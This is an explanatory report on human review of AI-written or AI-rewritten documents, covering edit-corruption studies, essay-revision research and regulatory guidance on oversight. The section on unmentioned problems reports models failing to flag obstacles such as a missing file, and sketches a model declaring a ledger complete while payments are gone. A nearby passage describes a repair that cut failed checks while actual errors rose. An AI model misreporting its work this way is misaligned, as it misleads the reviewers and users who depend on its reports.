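# Human review checkpoints for documents that AI writes or rewrites

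## What a review checkpoint is and what an AI rewrite can change

Businesses, hospitals and public offices now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to draft, correct and shorten documents. Most of these organisations say that a person checks the result before it goes out. A review checkpoint is a fixed point in a workflow where a named person must inspect an AI change and can accept, correct, reject or undo it before the document moves on. How much protection this gives depends on what the model did to the text and how much of that the person can see.

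People usually give the model existing text to work on, so there is an original even if the reviewer isn't shown it. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* summarises a study with data to mid-2025, in which two-thirds of writing requests were to modify text the user supplied. David Deming, a co-author of that study, told Harvard University (2025) that most "writing" use involved tasks such as summarising a document or "cutting 1,000 words down to 800".

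### How a language model edits

A word processor changes only the characters a user selects. By default, a language model reads the text and the instruction, then writes a whole new version one word or word fragment at a time, picking each based on its probability given everything before it. Even the unchanged sentences have been reproduced by the model. Nothing in this process prevents the model from changing sentences the instruction didn't cover, so a request to fix the commas can also change a verb in another sentence.

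The alternative is a targeted replacement, in which the model specifies the text to change and the new text, and ordinary software makes the swap. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) explains that a model without tools outputs the whole modified file, while a model with tools can search and replace, which in principle lowers the risk of accidental damage elsewhere. The product's developer decides which method a user gets. In *Introducing canvas* (2024), which announced an editing window for ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had trained GPT-4o to make targeted edits when the user selected text, "otherwise favoring rewrites".

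Targeted replacement limits where a model can do damage, but the model still determines how much text is replaced. The clearest measurements come from computer code, where a researcher can plant a small bug and know how small the repair should be. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave 20 leading models a function with a one-line bug. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, although the one-line fix passed the same five tests. Across 400 planted-bug tasks and 50 model configurations, asking models to keep as much of the original as possible cut the average excess change by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, on a measure where zero means no more change than the bug required. These results may not carry over to prose, which has no equivalent tests to show that a document still works.

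### What the reviewer can compare with

When a model drafts a document from scratch, the reviewer has no earlier version to compare it with. The reviewer can check the draft only against the facts and the sources, for example by confirming that a cited report exists and contains the figure attributed to it.

An AI rewrite is a new version of an existing text that an AI system produces when asked to correct, polish, shorten, expand or restructure it. The reviewer can compare the rewrite with the original, most easily through a diff, which shows exactly which words changed. According to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, Copilot changes the document directly, and its edits appear as tracked changes only if Track Changes is on. Hendrich (2026), in *Copilot in Word*, announced word-level tracking for legal and financial users that April, with a sample prompt that asks Copilot not to rewrite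 whole sentences unless necessary. The advice makes sense because a diff gives every change the same prominence. A deleted "not" stands out no more than a moved comma, and after a thorough restructuring almost all the text is marked as changed.

In delegated editing, a person asks an AI system to make a series of changes to a document, with little or no human checking between them. Laban and colleagues point out that people who delegate may lack the expertise or time to review the changes. A reviewer needs to compare the result with the last version a person approved. The original is less useful for comparison because most of the differences from it are changes the user requested. If nobody approves a version along the way, an error made while following the third instruction becomes part of the text the AI edits for the fourth. Laban and colleagues found that such errors accumulate over long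 runs.

### Kinds of damage

Deletion removes content, such as the eggs from a recipe. Corruption leaves content in place but makes it wrong, as in Laban and colleagues' example of 200 grams of butter becoming 800. Meaning drift is an unrequested change to a text's claims, or to their strength or scope. A model can also invent content by adding a fact, condition or reference that neither the author nor any source supplied. It can also make the author's voice less distinctive.

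Several of these changes can appear in one sentence. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three commercial models to revise essays that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. One student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars do not outweigh the cons, and so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Told to fix grammar without changing content, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps", which is meaning drift. It also added a claim that the tension of the transition would last until production costs came down, which the student's passage does not contain. Finally, it reversed the student's reason, so the edited sentence says that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits but still concludes that America is not ready. The model also had an expert's comments on the essay, which may explain some of the additions but hardly explain the reversal.

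The same paper has an example of lost voice. Another student compared Google's cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the passage, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the film and wrote of "futuristic fiction" and a "tangible reality". A fact-checker would pass the new version because it adds nothing false, and only the author, or someone who knows how the author writes, is likely to mind the change.

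Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, observed that LLMs often scatter their edits and notably change the meaning, while human editors tend to group dependent changes into one self-contained edit and keep the meaning. They trained a model to edit as humans do, so that a user could accept or reject each sentence-level suggestion separately. If a reviewer can only accept or reject a whole rewritten paragraph, and it contains a correct comma and a wrong verb, they have to accept the verb to get the comma or make the correction by hand.

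### The five properties of a checkpoint

A working checkpoint has a named reviewer, something to compare the text against, enough time, the authority to reject, and a way to undo changes. Regulators list much the same properties for human review of automated decisions about people. In its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks the EU's own institutions whether they have defined the reviewer's tasks in writing, stated in the job description that the reviewer may override the system, capped the workload for each shift, and kept a record of every override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers of high-risk AI systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output. An ordinary office memo falls outside that category, so for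 most documents the five properties are a matter of good practice.

Suppose such a memo contains the sentence "The supplier may miss the June delivery." Someone asks an AI to make the memo crisper, and the sentence becomes "The supplier will miss the June delivery." The memo then goes to the director's office, where whichever assistant is on duty applies a scanned signature, so no particular person answers for the check. The folder holds only the final version, and forty other documents are due by noon. The form has a button for signing but none for sending the memo back. The editing tool has saved over the earlier draft, and as soon as the memo is signed, the system emails it to the purchasing team, who cancel the order. The file shows human approval even though all five properties were missing.

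*Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a real-world case similar to this signature. A recruiting manager can see every candidate's score and answers but only glances at the low scorers before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as fully automated, even though a person clicked the button. Its test is whether someone with the authority, discretion and competence to change the decision can exercise real influence before it takes effect.

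Reviewers with formal authority to override a result may also find it hard to use that authority in practice. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people between 2014 and 2019. Client advisors had the right to override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* notes that an interface can also push people towards approval if approving takes one click but rejecting takes several steps or a written justification.

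The five properties leave out the reviewer's intentions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly. Authority and an undo button give the reviewer causal power, and having the original document and enough time provides much of the knowledge, but no workflow supplies the intentions. According to the EDPS, staff on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients, were formally responsible for validating the notices, but their targets rewarded volume and many processed the notices without proper review. The five properties make a real check possible, but whether it happens depends partly on what the organisation pays and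 praises people for.

### The argument for checkpoints

The case for putting a person between the model and the reader rests on four premises:

1. AI edits sometimes do serious harm.
2. The harm is often not visible in the finished text.
3. A person can find it at tolerable cost.
4. Finding it before release is cheaper than finding it after.

The reversal in the essay edit above could plausibly cause serious harm in a contract or a discharge letter. A checkpoint suits a tool that makes errors only sometimes. The EDPS holds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not go into production at all.

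The harm is hard to see because these models are good at producing polished text. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, observe that length, polish and coherence used to be rough but informative signals of effort, so weak work tended to look weak. A model produces the polish at no extra effort, whether or not the substance is there. Laban and colleagues call the errors they found "sparse but severe", so a reader who checks only a page or two may find nothing wrong and miss serious errors elsewhere.

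The review burden is the time and attention needed to find the harm in AI text, whether the author, an assigned reviewer or the reader does the checking. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang estimate that a 50-page report generated in 15 to 30 minutes takes hours to check. They say the reviewer's share of the total effort has risen from about 20 percent to more than 80, and that reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes "let it go". These are estimates from an opinion piece that draws on an industry panel, not timed measurements, but the direction is plausible. If the reviewer does let it go, the burden moves to the recipient. Kate Niederhoffer and colleagues, in a *Harvard Business Review* passage that Willison (2025) reproduces, describe readers who have to interpret, correct or redo polished but hollow work. Smaller edits are easier to review. When Zhu and colleagues showed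 three developers pairs of working repairs and asked which was easier to review, the majority chose the one with less excess change in about 95 percent of the cases they could decide.

A reviewer with enough time may still miss an error because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for such evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias in fields such as aviation. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on advice that is wrong. A smoothly rewritten paragraph with no warning attached makes the first more likely. The same report finds that the strength of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, so a well-designed checkpoint may be able to reduce it.

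Reliance means acting on AI text without independently checking it. Over-reliance is doing this when the text is wrong, and under-reliance is ignoring or redoing text that was sound. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more generally, as reliance on LLMs "beyond their warranted capabilities", but a reviewer checking one document needs to know whether that document is right. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work*, report that 66 percent of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. That figure covers all reliance, including cases where the output was sound.

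As an example of what an early catch can save, Lockey and Gillespie cite Deloitte Australia, which apologised publicly after AI-generated errors came to light in an A$440,000 government report. A clumsy phrase in an internal note, by contrast, takes less effort to fix when a colleague notices it than to look for in advance. The University of Kent's post warns that compulsory review of hundreds of low-risk items becomes routine and adds work for very little protection. Early review is therefore worthwhile for some documents but not others, depending on how much work it takes.

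The harder conflict is between the claim that the harm is invisible in the finished text and the claim that a person can find it with reasonable effort. The less visible the harm is, the less a reviewer can find by reading the final version carefully. The reviewer has to go back to the original or the sources, which takes longer, and fully checking a draft that AI wrote from scratch can be almost as much work as writing it oneself. Both claims can hold when the comparison is quick, as with a short diff or a handful of references, but not when a reviewer has twenty minutes for a 50-page report with no sources attached. Experiments with proposal reviewers and doctors, and the record of consultancies, courts and police forces, provide evidence on which of these situations people are in.

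## Twenty delegated edits in a row: the DELEGATE-52 experiment

How often someone should check a delegated document depends on how often the model damages it, and on whether the damage comes from many small errors or a few large ones. Laban and colleagues measured both in April 2026 with a test called DELEGATE-52. They simulated a user who has a language model make 20 edits in a row to a document, without checking any along the way.

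### How the test works

Damage from editing is hard to measure, because an edit is meant to change the document. Normally someone would have to write the correct result by hand for comparison, which takes too much work for thousands of edits. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every instruction with a second one that reverses it.

One document in the experiment is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The forward instruction is to split the ledger into separate files, one for each expense category. The backward instruction is to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes on this round trip would end up with the ledger it started from. If a payment has vanished or an amount has changed, the model made an error while splitting or merging, but the test can't show at which step.

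Each edit happens in a new session. When the model merges the files, it has the current files but not the original ledger, so it can't recover a lost payment. The merged ledger then becomes the starting point for the next round trip, which might convert the amounts to euros and back. A chain of ten round trips makes 20 interactions. The ledger has ten different edits, but most documents have fewer. When a document's edits run out, the experiment shuffles and repeats them.

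The full test covers 52 professional fields, from crystallography and music notation to recipes and film subtitles, with about six documents for each. Every document comes with its own edits and a set of distractors, which are related files that the edits don't need. The ledger's distractors, for example, include the organisation's expense policy. Laban and colleagues call each of these 310 packages a work environment. The documents are real ones found online, and most are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes).

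Some useful edits lose information. If a model sorts the sections of a report alphabetically, the result doesn't show the original order. In such cases the instruction also includes a step to record that order in a separate file, so that the edit can be undone.

### What the score measures

The main measure is the reconstruction score after k interactions, or RS@k. RS@20 compares the original document with the version that comes back after 20 interactions. A score of 100 means the content is the same.

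For each type of document, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser, a program that breaks the text into its meaningful parts. Counting changed characters would be a poor measure, because "200 g" and "0.2 kg" look different but mean the same, while changing 200 to 800 alters one character and quadruples the amount. The recipe parser extracts ingredients, steps and tips, then compares each with the original. Ingredients and steps each count for 40 percent of the score, and tips for 20 percent. In a ledger, the basic parts are the entries. To test a parser, the researchers removed parts of a document and confirmed that the score fell at least in proportion, so that removing a quarter of the parts gave a score of 75 or less.

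One wrong quantity in a short list of ingredients can lower the score more than a missing paragraph of tips, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. The abstract's statement that leading models corrupt "an average of 25% of document content" refers to an average loss of 25 points on these scales. Asking an AI to judge the damage would have been simpler than using parsers, but on the harder cases GPT 5.4's ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the parsers' scores.

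A model could get a perfect score by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits. By its classification, the models attempted all or part of the instruction in 93.8 percent of the edits. They attempted only part in 16.7 percent, which probably made those edits easier to reverse and the scores a little too high.

### Results for 19 models

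Every model lost content as the chain went on. In the main experiment the models had no tools and wrote out the whole modified file each time. These are the scores for six of the 19:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
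| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The 19 models lost an average of 50 points over 20 interactions. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip and almost 16 points apart after ten. An organisation that tests a model on one or two edits therefore learns little about how the model will do over a long job.

Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models ready for delegated work, which Laban and colleagues define as scoring at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT 5.2, ordinary prose was damaged modestly more than repetitive, heavily structured text.

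In *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, the software developer Julien Danjou explains Python's success by arguing that delegation works where programmers have already built automatic checks, such as tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious code). Those checks can't be the direct cause here, because the models in the main experiment couldn't run tests or linters, but they may have helped during training. Laban and colleagues note that models tend to do best in fields where a program can verify an answer and so provide a training signal.

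### Length, distractors, tools and longer chains

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for some of the OpenAI models and found that document length mattered most. They cut five long documents down to several sizes and gave GPT 5.4 the same edits at each size. After 20 interactions, it scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens. The gap had been only seven points after the first round trip. Splitting a long report into sections and delegating each one separately might therefore reduce the damage, though the experiment didn't test that.

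The harm from the distractors also built up slowly. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after 20. Giving the model only the files it needs takes the user little effort and helps more on longer jobs.

In another experiment, the researchers extended the chain to 100 interactions. The loss slowed but didn't stop, and GPT 5.4 ended at 58.7.

Surprisingly, four models that could read files, write files and run Python code finished about six points lower on average than they had without these tools. GPT 5.4 lost about three points. Simon Willison, also a software developer, was "suspicious" of this finding in an online discussion of the paper. He pointed out that a model that reads a whole file and then writes a whole file is still doing the same risky thing as it would without tools, with an extra step. Modern coding assistants have commands for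 replacing specific parts of a file. The test offered none, although a model could have written Python code to do the same job.

The logs partly support Willison. GPT 5.4 used only code in 45 percent of its edits and only wrote out files in 49 percent, so about half the time it made no targeted edits with the tools. But a replace command helps less with splitting a ledger into categories than with correcting one entry, and Laban and colleagues deliberately chose edits that no short program could complete. They also describe their setup as basic. The experiment shows that tools don't automatically prevent damage, but we can't infer much from it about a well-designed editing product.

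### A few large failures

Although the average scores fall smoothly, in individual chains the document comes back almost perfect from many round trips, and then one goes badly wrong. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score drops by at least ten points. These failures account for about 80 percent of all the loss, and for 86 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better models have fewer of them and tend to have them later.

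A reviewer who samples a page or two can therefore easily miss the damage, and even one who reads everything may miss it. Danjou argues that people are bad at noticing rare anomalies in output that otherwise looks normal. He cites no study, but the claim fits what is known about automation bias.

The type of damage also differs between models. For the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, deletion accounts for 70 to 73 percent of the loss. For Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet it accounts for only 22 to 27 percent, and the rest is corruption. The contrast was smaller in a second analysis that sorted individual failures by type, where deletion made up 28 percent of failures for Claude 4.6 Opus and 43 percent for GPT 4o.

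GPT 4o lost about 85 points over 20 interactions, roughly 60 to deletion and 25 to corruption. Claude 4.6 Opus lost about 27, perhaps 7 to deletion and 20 to corruption. These splits come from a rough multiplication, using a breakdown that covers only 38 of the 52 fields. Still, they suggest that the stronger model deletes much less content but corrupts nearly as much.

Deletion is the easier of the two to notice. In a case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the professor also lost a year of lecture notes, which is too much to overlook. Simple arithmetic can often reveal smaller deletions. A treasurer who counts a ledger's entries and adds up the amounts before and after an edit will catch a missing payment, and usually a changed amount. But if the edit changed a payee, the totals will still match, and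 someone has to compare the entries themselves to find the error.

### The chance of a failure over ten round trips

Critical failure rates can help estimate how far apart checkpoints can be. After one round trip, 6.5 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's chains had a critical failure. If every later round trip carried the same independent risk, about 49 percent of chains would have had at least one critical failure after ten round trips (1 − 0.935¹⁰). Laban and colleagues observed 38.1 percent.

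| Round trips | Expected if independent (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| 6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| 8 | 41.6 | 36.2 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 38.1 |

The starting figure of 6.5 percent is imprecise. If each of the 310 environments ran once, it represents about 20 failures, and 15 would have lowered the forecast to 39 percent. Still, the risk does seem to have fallen late in the experiment. The forecast stays close to the observations for the first six round trips, when the risk averaged about 6.2 percent per trip, but the average was only about 2.3 percent over the last four.

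Repeated edits are a likely reason. Each document has about seven edits on average, so many chains would have started repeating edits around the seventh or eighth round trip. When Laban and colleagues ran chains that repeated one edit ten times, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied. A model is apparently less likely to damage a document when it repeats an edit it has already made and undone.

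Another possible reason is that failures cluster in certain documents or tasks. If some documents are fragile and others are nearly safe, the fragile ones fail early, and the chains that remain are mostly the safe ones. The risk would then fall from the start, before any edit had been repeated. Gemini's figures show no clear sign of this, but two other models' figures do. If failures were independent, 52 percent of Claude 4.6 Opus's chains and 53 percent of GPT 5.4's would have had a critical failure after five round trips. The observed figures were 40.4 and 42.5 percent, so some documents or edits seem to be much riskier than others, at least for these models.

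### Where to put the checkpoints

At Gemini's early failure rate, a person who checked after every round trip would find a critical failure about 6 percent of the time, while someone who waited for six round trips would find at least one in about a third of the documents. Frequent checks keep a damaged file from becoming the basis for further edits and leave the reviewer only a short stretch of work to search for the cause and redo, though they don't make the next edit any safer.

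Checking the first edit and then trusting the rest would work badly, because a good first edit is weak evidence that later ones will be good. Of the Gemini chains that had a critical failure at some point, only about one in six had it in the first round trip.

A fixed interval, such as every fifth edit, isn't ideal either. If new kinds of edit are the main risk, the first conversion to euros is worth checking even when the ten routine edits before it went well. If the risk depends on the document, one failure is a reason to check that document more closely from then on. Long files are also worth checking sooner, given how badly GPT 5.4 did with the longest ones.

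The type of edit also gives some guidance. In tests of single round trips with GPT 5.2, edits that split, merged or classified content did worse than local changes to the text, and edits that combined five kinds of operation averaged 82.6, compared with 94.0 for those with only one. These relationships were weak, with correlations below 0.1, so they might help reviewers decide which edits to check first, but they don't justify leaving the others unchecked.

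The percentages shouldn't go straight into an office procedure, because they describe pairs of edits made to one set of documents by models from early 2026. An organisation could get its own figures by running its documents through a few reversible edits and comparing the results with the originals.

### How far the results apply

Microsoft's later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test for long jobs with little human checking between steps. The test doesn't measure whether a model completed the task well or whether the user was satisfied. The researchers put the loss for strong models at roughly 19 to 34 percent over 20 interactions, and below 1 percent for Python. They also warn that their simple tool setup doesn't represent commercial products, which can reduce the damage with "verification loops, orchestration,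 and domain-specific tooling".

That last point is reasonable, but Microsoft sells such products, and the note includes no measurements of how much these measures help. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) offers a little evidence from tests of two smaller models, DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, which had to keep sets of related files consistent as their sources changed. In one comparison, feedback from an automatic checker cut the share of inconsistent files by 7.5 percentage points compared with letting the model review its own work, but the uncertainty ranged from no benefit to about 17 points. In one case, the model made a later file agree with an earlier one that was itself incorrect. This repair reduced the number of failed checks from three to two, so a reviewer who saw only that number would have thought the work was improving, but the number of items that were actually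 wrong rose from four to six.

DELEGATE-52 probably exaggerates the risk in some ways, because its edits reorganise whole documents, which is harder than most of what people ask for in an ordinary memo, and half of them undo work that a real user would have wanted to keep. It probably understates the risk in other ways, because its documents are short and its instructions are complete. Laban and colleagues expect that vaguer requests, spread over a conversation, would make the losses larger.

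The experiment uses only reversible edits, so it can't include the very common request to "improve the style", which has no single correct inverse. The results therefore cover restructuring and converting documents. Claims about a single revision of finished prose need separate evidence.

### Newer models and related tests

The models have improved fast. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. At that pace, a model would have reached 100 around November 2026, although the last few points may be harder to gain. The scores date from spring 2026, and all 19 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results probably overstate the damage that the best current models would do.

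Later tests of related problems suggest that better tools haven't removed them. *DocOps*, published in July 2026, tested AI agents on files in their native formats, with various combinations of models and tools. Performance fell substantially when a task had more steps that depended on one another, or when the agent had to preserve the file's internal structure. The agents also failed repeatedly at verifying their own results.

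Some of this damage isn't visible on the page. *WordEval* (November 2026), a test of agents that edit Word documents, was designed to expose failures that can't be seen in the visible text or screenshots. For example, a page number typed by hand looks the same as an automatic one until the document gets longer. According to the paper, a high score on its controlled tasks doesn't show that an agent is safe over a long series of edits.

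A model can also leave a document wrong by changing too little. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested whether AI systems update dependent statements when one fact in a scientific manuscript changes. If the number of participants goes from 400 to 40, a later reference to "our large sample" has to change as well. The best of five systems missed roughly 30 percent of the difficult cases, in which the dependent statement doesn't repeat the fact. A diff is little help here because the error is in an unchanged sentence.

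*RevGuard* (2026) deals with the moment when an edit becomes final. It describes an agent that reads a paper in order to change its title. While the agent works, a co-author revises a section. The agent then saves the whole file as it first read it, with the correct new title but without the co-author's revision. *RevGuard* proposes tying each edit to a particular version of the document and to a fixed scope. The agent can prepare, preview and roll back an edit, but it can't quietly widen the scope once the edit is ready. This would give a human reviewer a stable edit to approve, but the reviewer would still have to check whether a new amount inside the permitted passage is right.

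### When the model doesn't mention a problem

Reviewers would have an easier job if the model flagged where it had trouble. DELEGATE-52 scores only the documents, so it doesn't show whether models do this. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour that developers and users don't want, and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

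In the ledger example, suppose the file of travel expenses is missing when the model merges the categories. The model merges the rest and reports that the ledger is complete. The treasurer receives a tidy document with every travel payment missing, and the model's message gives the treasurer no reason to check it.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so it is worth asking a model to list every file it couldn't open and every step it skipped, and giving the reviewer that list. An empty list is still weak evidence that the document is sound, because a model can report a missing file but may give no sign that it copied an amount wrongly.

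## Asking AI to revise finished writing

DELEGATE-52 couldn't test the most open-ended request people make about a finished text, "make it better." Researchers can measure how much the new version differs from the old one and ask readers which they prefer. One result doesn't predict the other well, because a rewrite can replace half the words in a report without improving it, and restoring a single missing "not" can greatly improve a paragraph.

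### Essays on money and happiness

Abdulhai and colleagues ran two studies of essays. In the first, they asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 of them to write without AI. The other 55 could use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model built into the writing page, however they liked.

The researchers counted 28 people as light users, because these participants estimated that the model had written less than 40 percent of their essay and the chat logs matched. Another 12 refused to let it write any of the text, and the remaining 27 were heavy users.

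A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorted the essays into those that argued yes, argued no or stayed neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the group without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 percent of the essays written without AI were neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51 percent. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the group without AI. Light users' ratings were similar to those of the group without AI.

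Participants were randomly assigned access to the model but chose how much to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the group without AI isn't randomised. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let the model do the writing, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, but the headline figure leaves out the light users.

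Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays failed to convey their real opinions. The study can't show this, because the opening questionnaire covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not money. One of the chats they reproduce suggests a more ordinary explanation, that the model wrote a balanced essay because the participant had asked for one. The participant requested an objective opening, then a subjective one, and then a passage that did justice to both.

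### The same drafts revised by students and by models

The earlier example of a reversed argument about self-driving cars came from the second study. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the instructions in that study, so self-selection wasn't a problem. They took 86 of the students' essays on self-driving cars. An expert had commented on each draft's claims, evidence and wording, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

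Each model received five instructions: revise the essay, make minimal edits, revise for grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, and expand it. The paper describes the minimal edits as necessary corrections only, but the prompt in its appendix is "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". The large changes that followed are therefore weak evidence of how models respond to a request for minimal edits. The grammar prompt matches its description more closely, but it doesn't tell the model to leave the content alone.

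The researchers used sentence embeddings to measure changes in meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, which work like the coordinates of a point. It is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so "the car crashed" should land nearer to "the vehicle had an accident" than to "the soup is cold". The distance between the points for a draft and its revision measures the size of the change, and an arrow from the draft to the revision shows its direction. Because nobody can draw hundreds of dimensions, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the essays varied most, then plotted the arrows on those axes.

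The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were longer under the general instruction and mostly parallel, ending in a part of the plot with no student essays. The models also changed the vocabulary more. On a measure that is zero when two texts use the same words in the same proportions, most of the students' revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while Claude Haiku, the model that shifted the essays least, averaged 0.476. Under the general instruction, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, which removes much of the first person.

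One of the essays opens with a car crash in which friends of the student's roommate swerved on a slippery road and hit a tree. The student goes on to list things that affect drivers in general, such as tiredness and alcohol, but never says what caused this crash. GPT-5 mini's general revision makes the road icy and attributes the crash to poor road conditions, impaired judgment and a lapse of attention. A reader of the revision could easily conclude that the driver had been drinking.

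The essay's position changed as well. In the draft, the student was wary of self-driving cars and said they wouldn't buy one. The model's revision and the student's own revision both took a clearer position than the draft, but in opposite directions. The model kept both of the draft's points and added that the writer supports the technology's continued development, while the student argued that society should not popularise self-driving cars at all.

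### Grammar-only edits

The paper's abstract stresses that the models changed the meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. Its appendix makes this less alarming. Without the expert's comments, the grammar edits moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. With the comments, they moved the essays about three times as far, by 0.033 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. The comments criticized the argument, and the models seem to have acted on those criticisms as well as the request to fix the grammar. On another embedding scale, the so-called minimal rewrites moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far as the grammar edits.

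Anyone who wants a proofread should therefore ask for it separately, without attaching a colleague's comments on the content. The result still needs checking, because edits that shift the meaning only slightly on average can still change a claim. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of the crash essay kept the slippery road and left the cause of the crash open. But it replaced the student's claim that self-driving cars would be electric, and so good for the environment, with the probably more defensible claim that they could help *if* they are electric.

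Specialists in grammar correction call unneeded changes of this kind over-correction. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, note that language models are good at making text more fluent but struggle to keep edits minimal. They have one model correct the same text several times and keep only the edits that appear in enough of the versions. The model tends to correct a real error the same way each time, while its optional changes vary. This should leave a reviewer with fewer changes to check, though it won't filter out an unwanted change that the model makes every time.

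*The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (2026) tested whether language models could identify a writer's first language, out of nine, from second-language English that had been edited to different degrees. Grammar correction removed obvious mistakes but often left the writer's characteristic word choices and phrasing, so the models could still identify the language in most cases. As the editing moved towards paraphrase, accuracy fell from 88.9 percent to 28.7 percent. Some writers would be glad to lose the traces of their first language, but others would feel that the text was no longer theirs.

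The essay study has two larger limits. First, it used three of the smaller, cheaper models in their families, and better ones are now available. Second, a shift in an essay's embedding doesn't show whether the essay got better or worse. Adding a strong argument shifts the embedding just as adding a weak one does, while deleting a "not" may hardly shift it at all. No reader in the study judged whether the revised essays were better than the drafts.

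### Whether readers prefer the revised version

Miletić and Falk (2026) put that question to readers in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* They had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve passages from 2022 papers on language technology, using ten prompts based on what colleagues and students said they typed, such as a request to polish the text. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of passages without being told which passage in each pair was the original.

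On a scale where 0 means no preference and 2 means the strongest preference for the AI version, readers' average preference was 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for excitement, and only 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness result could be due to chance. Readers preferred the original in a substantial share of the pairs. So even an old model made expert prose somewhat clearer on average, but an author who accepted every rewrite would have made some passages worse.

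Two features of the study may have made the AI versions look better than they were. Before showing anyone the pairs, Miletić and Falk removed passages in which the model had left obvious faults. The readers also hadn't written the passages, so they could judge which version read more smoothly but not whether it kept the author's meaning.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) reports a larger preference for edited text. Among research abstracts, 45 percent of participants chose the one written by a person and edited by an AI. The entirely human and entirely AI versions got 27 to 28 percent each. However, the result came mainly from participants who had information about where the abstracts came from, 55 percent of whom chose the edited one. Some of them may have liked the idea of an AI editing a person's work as much as the text itself.

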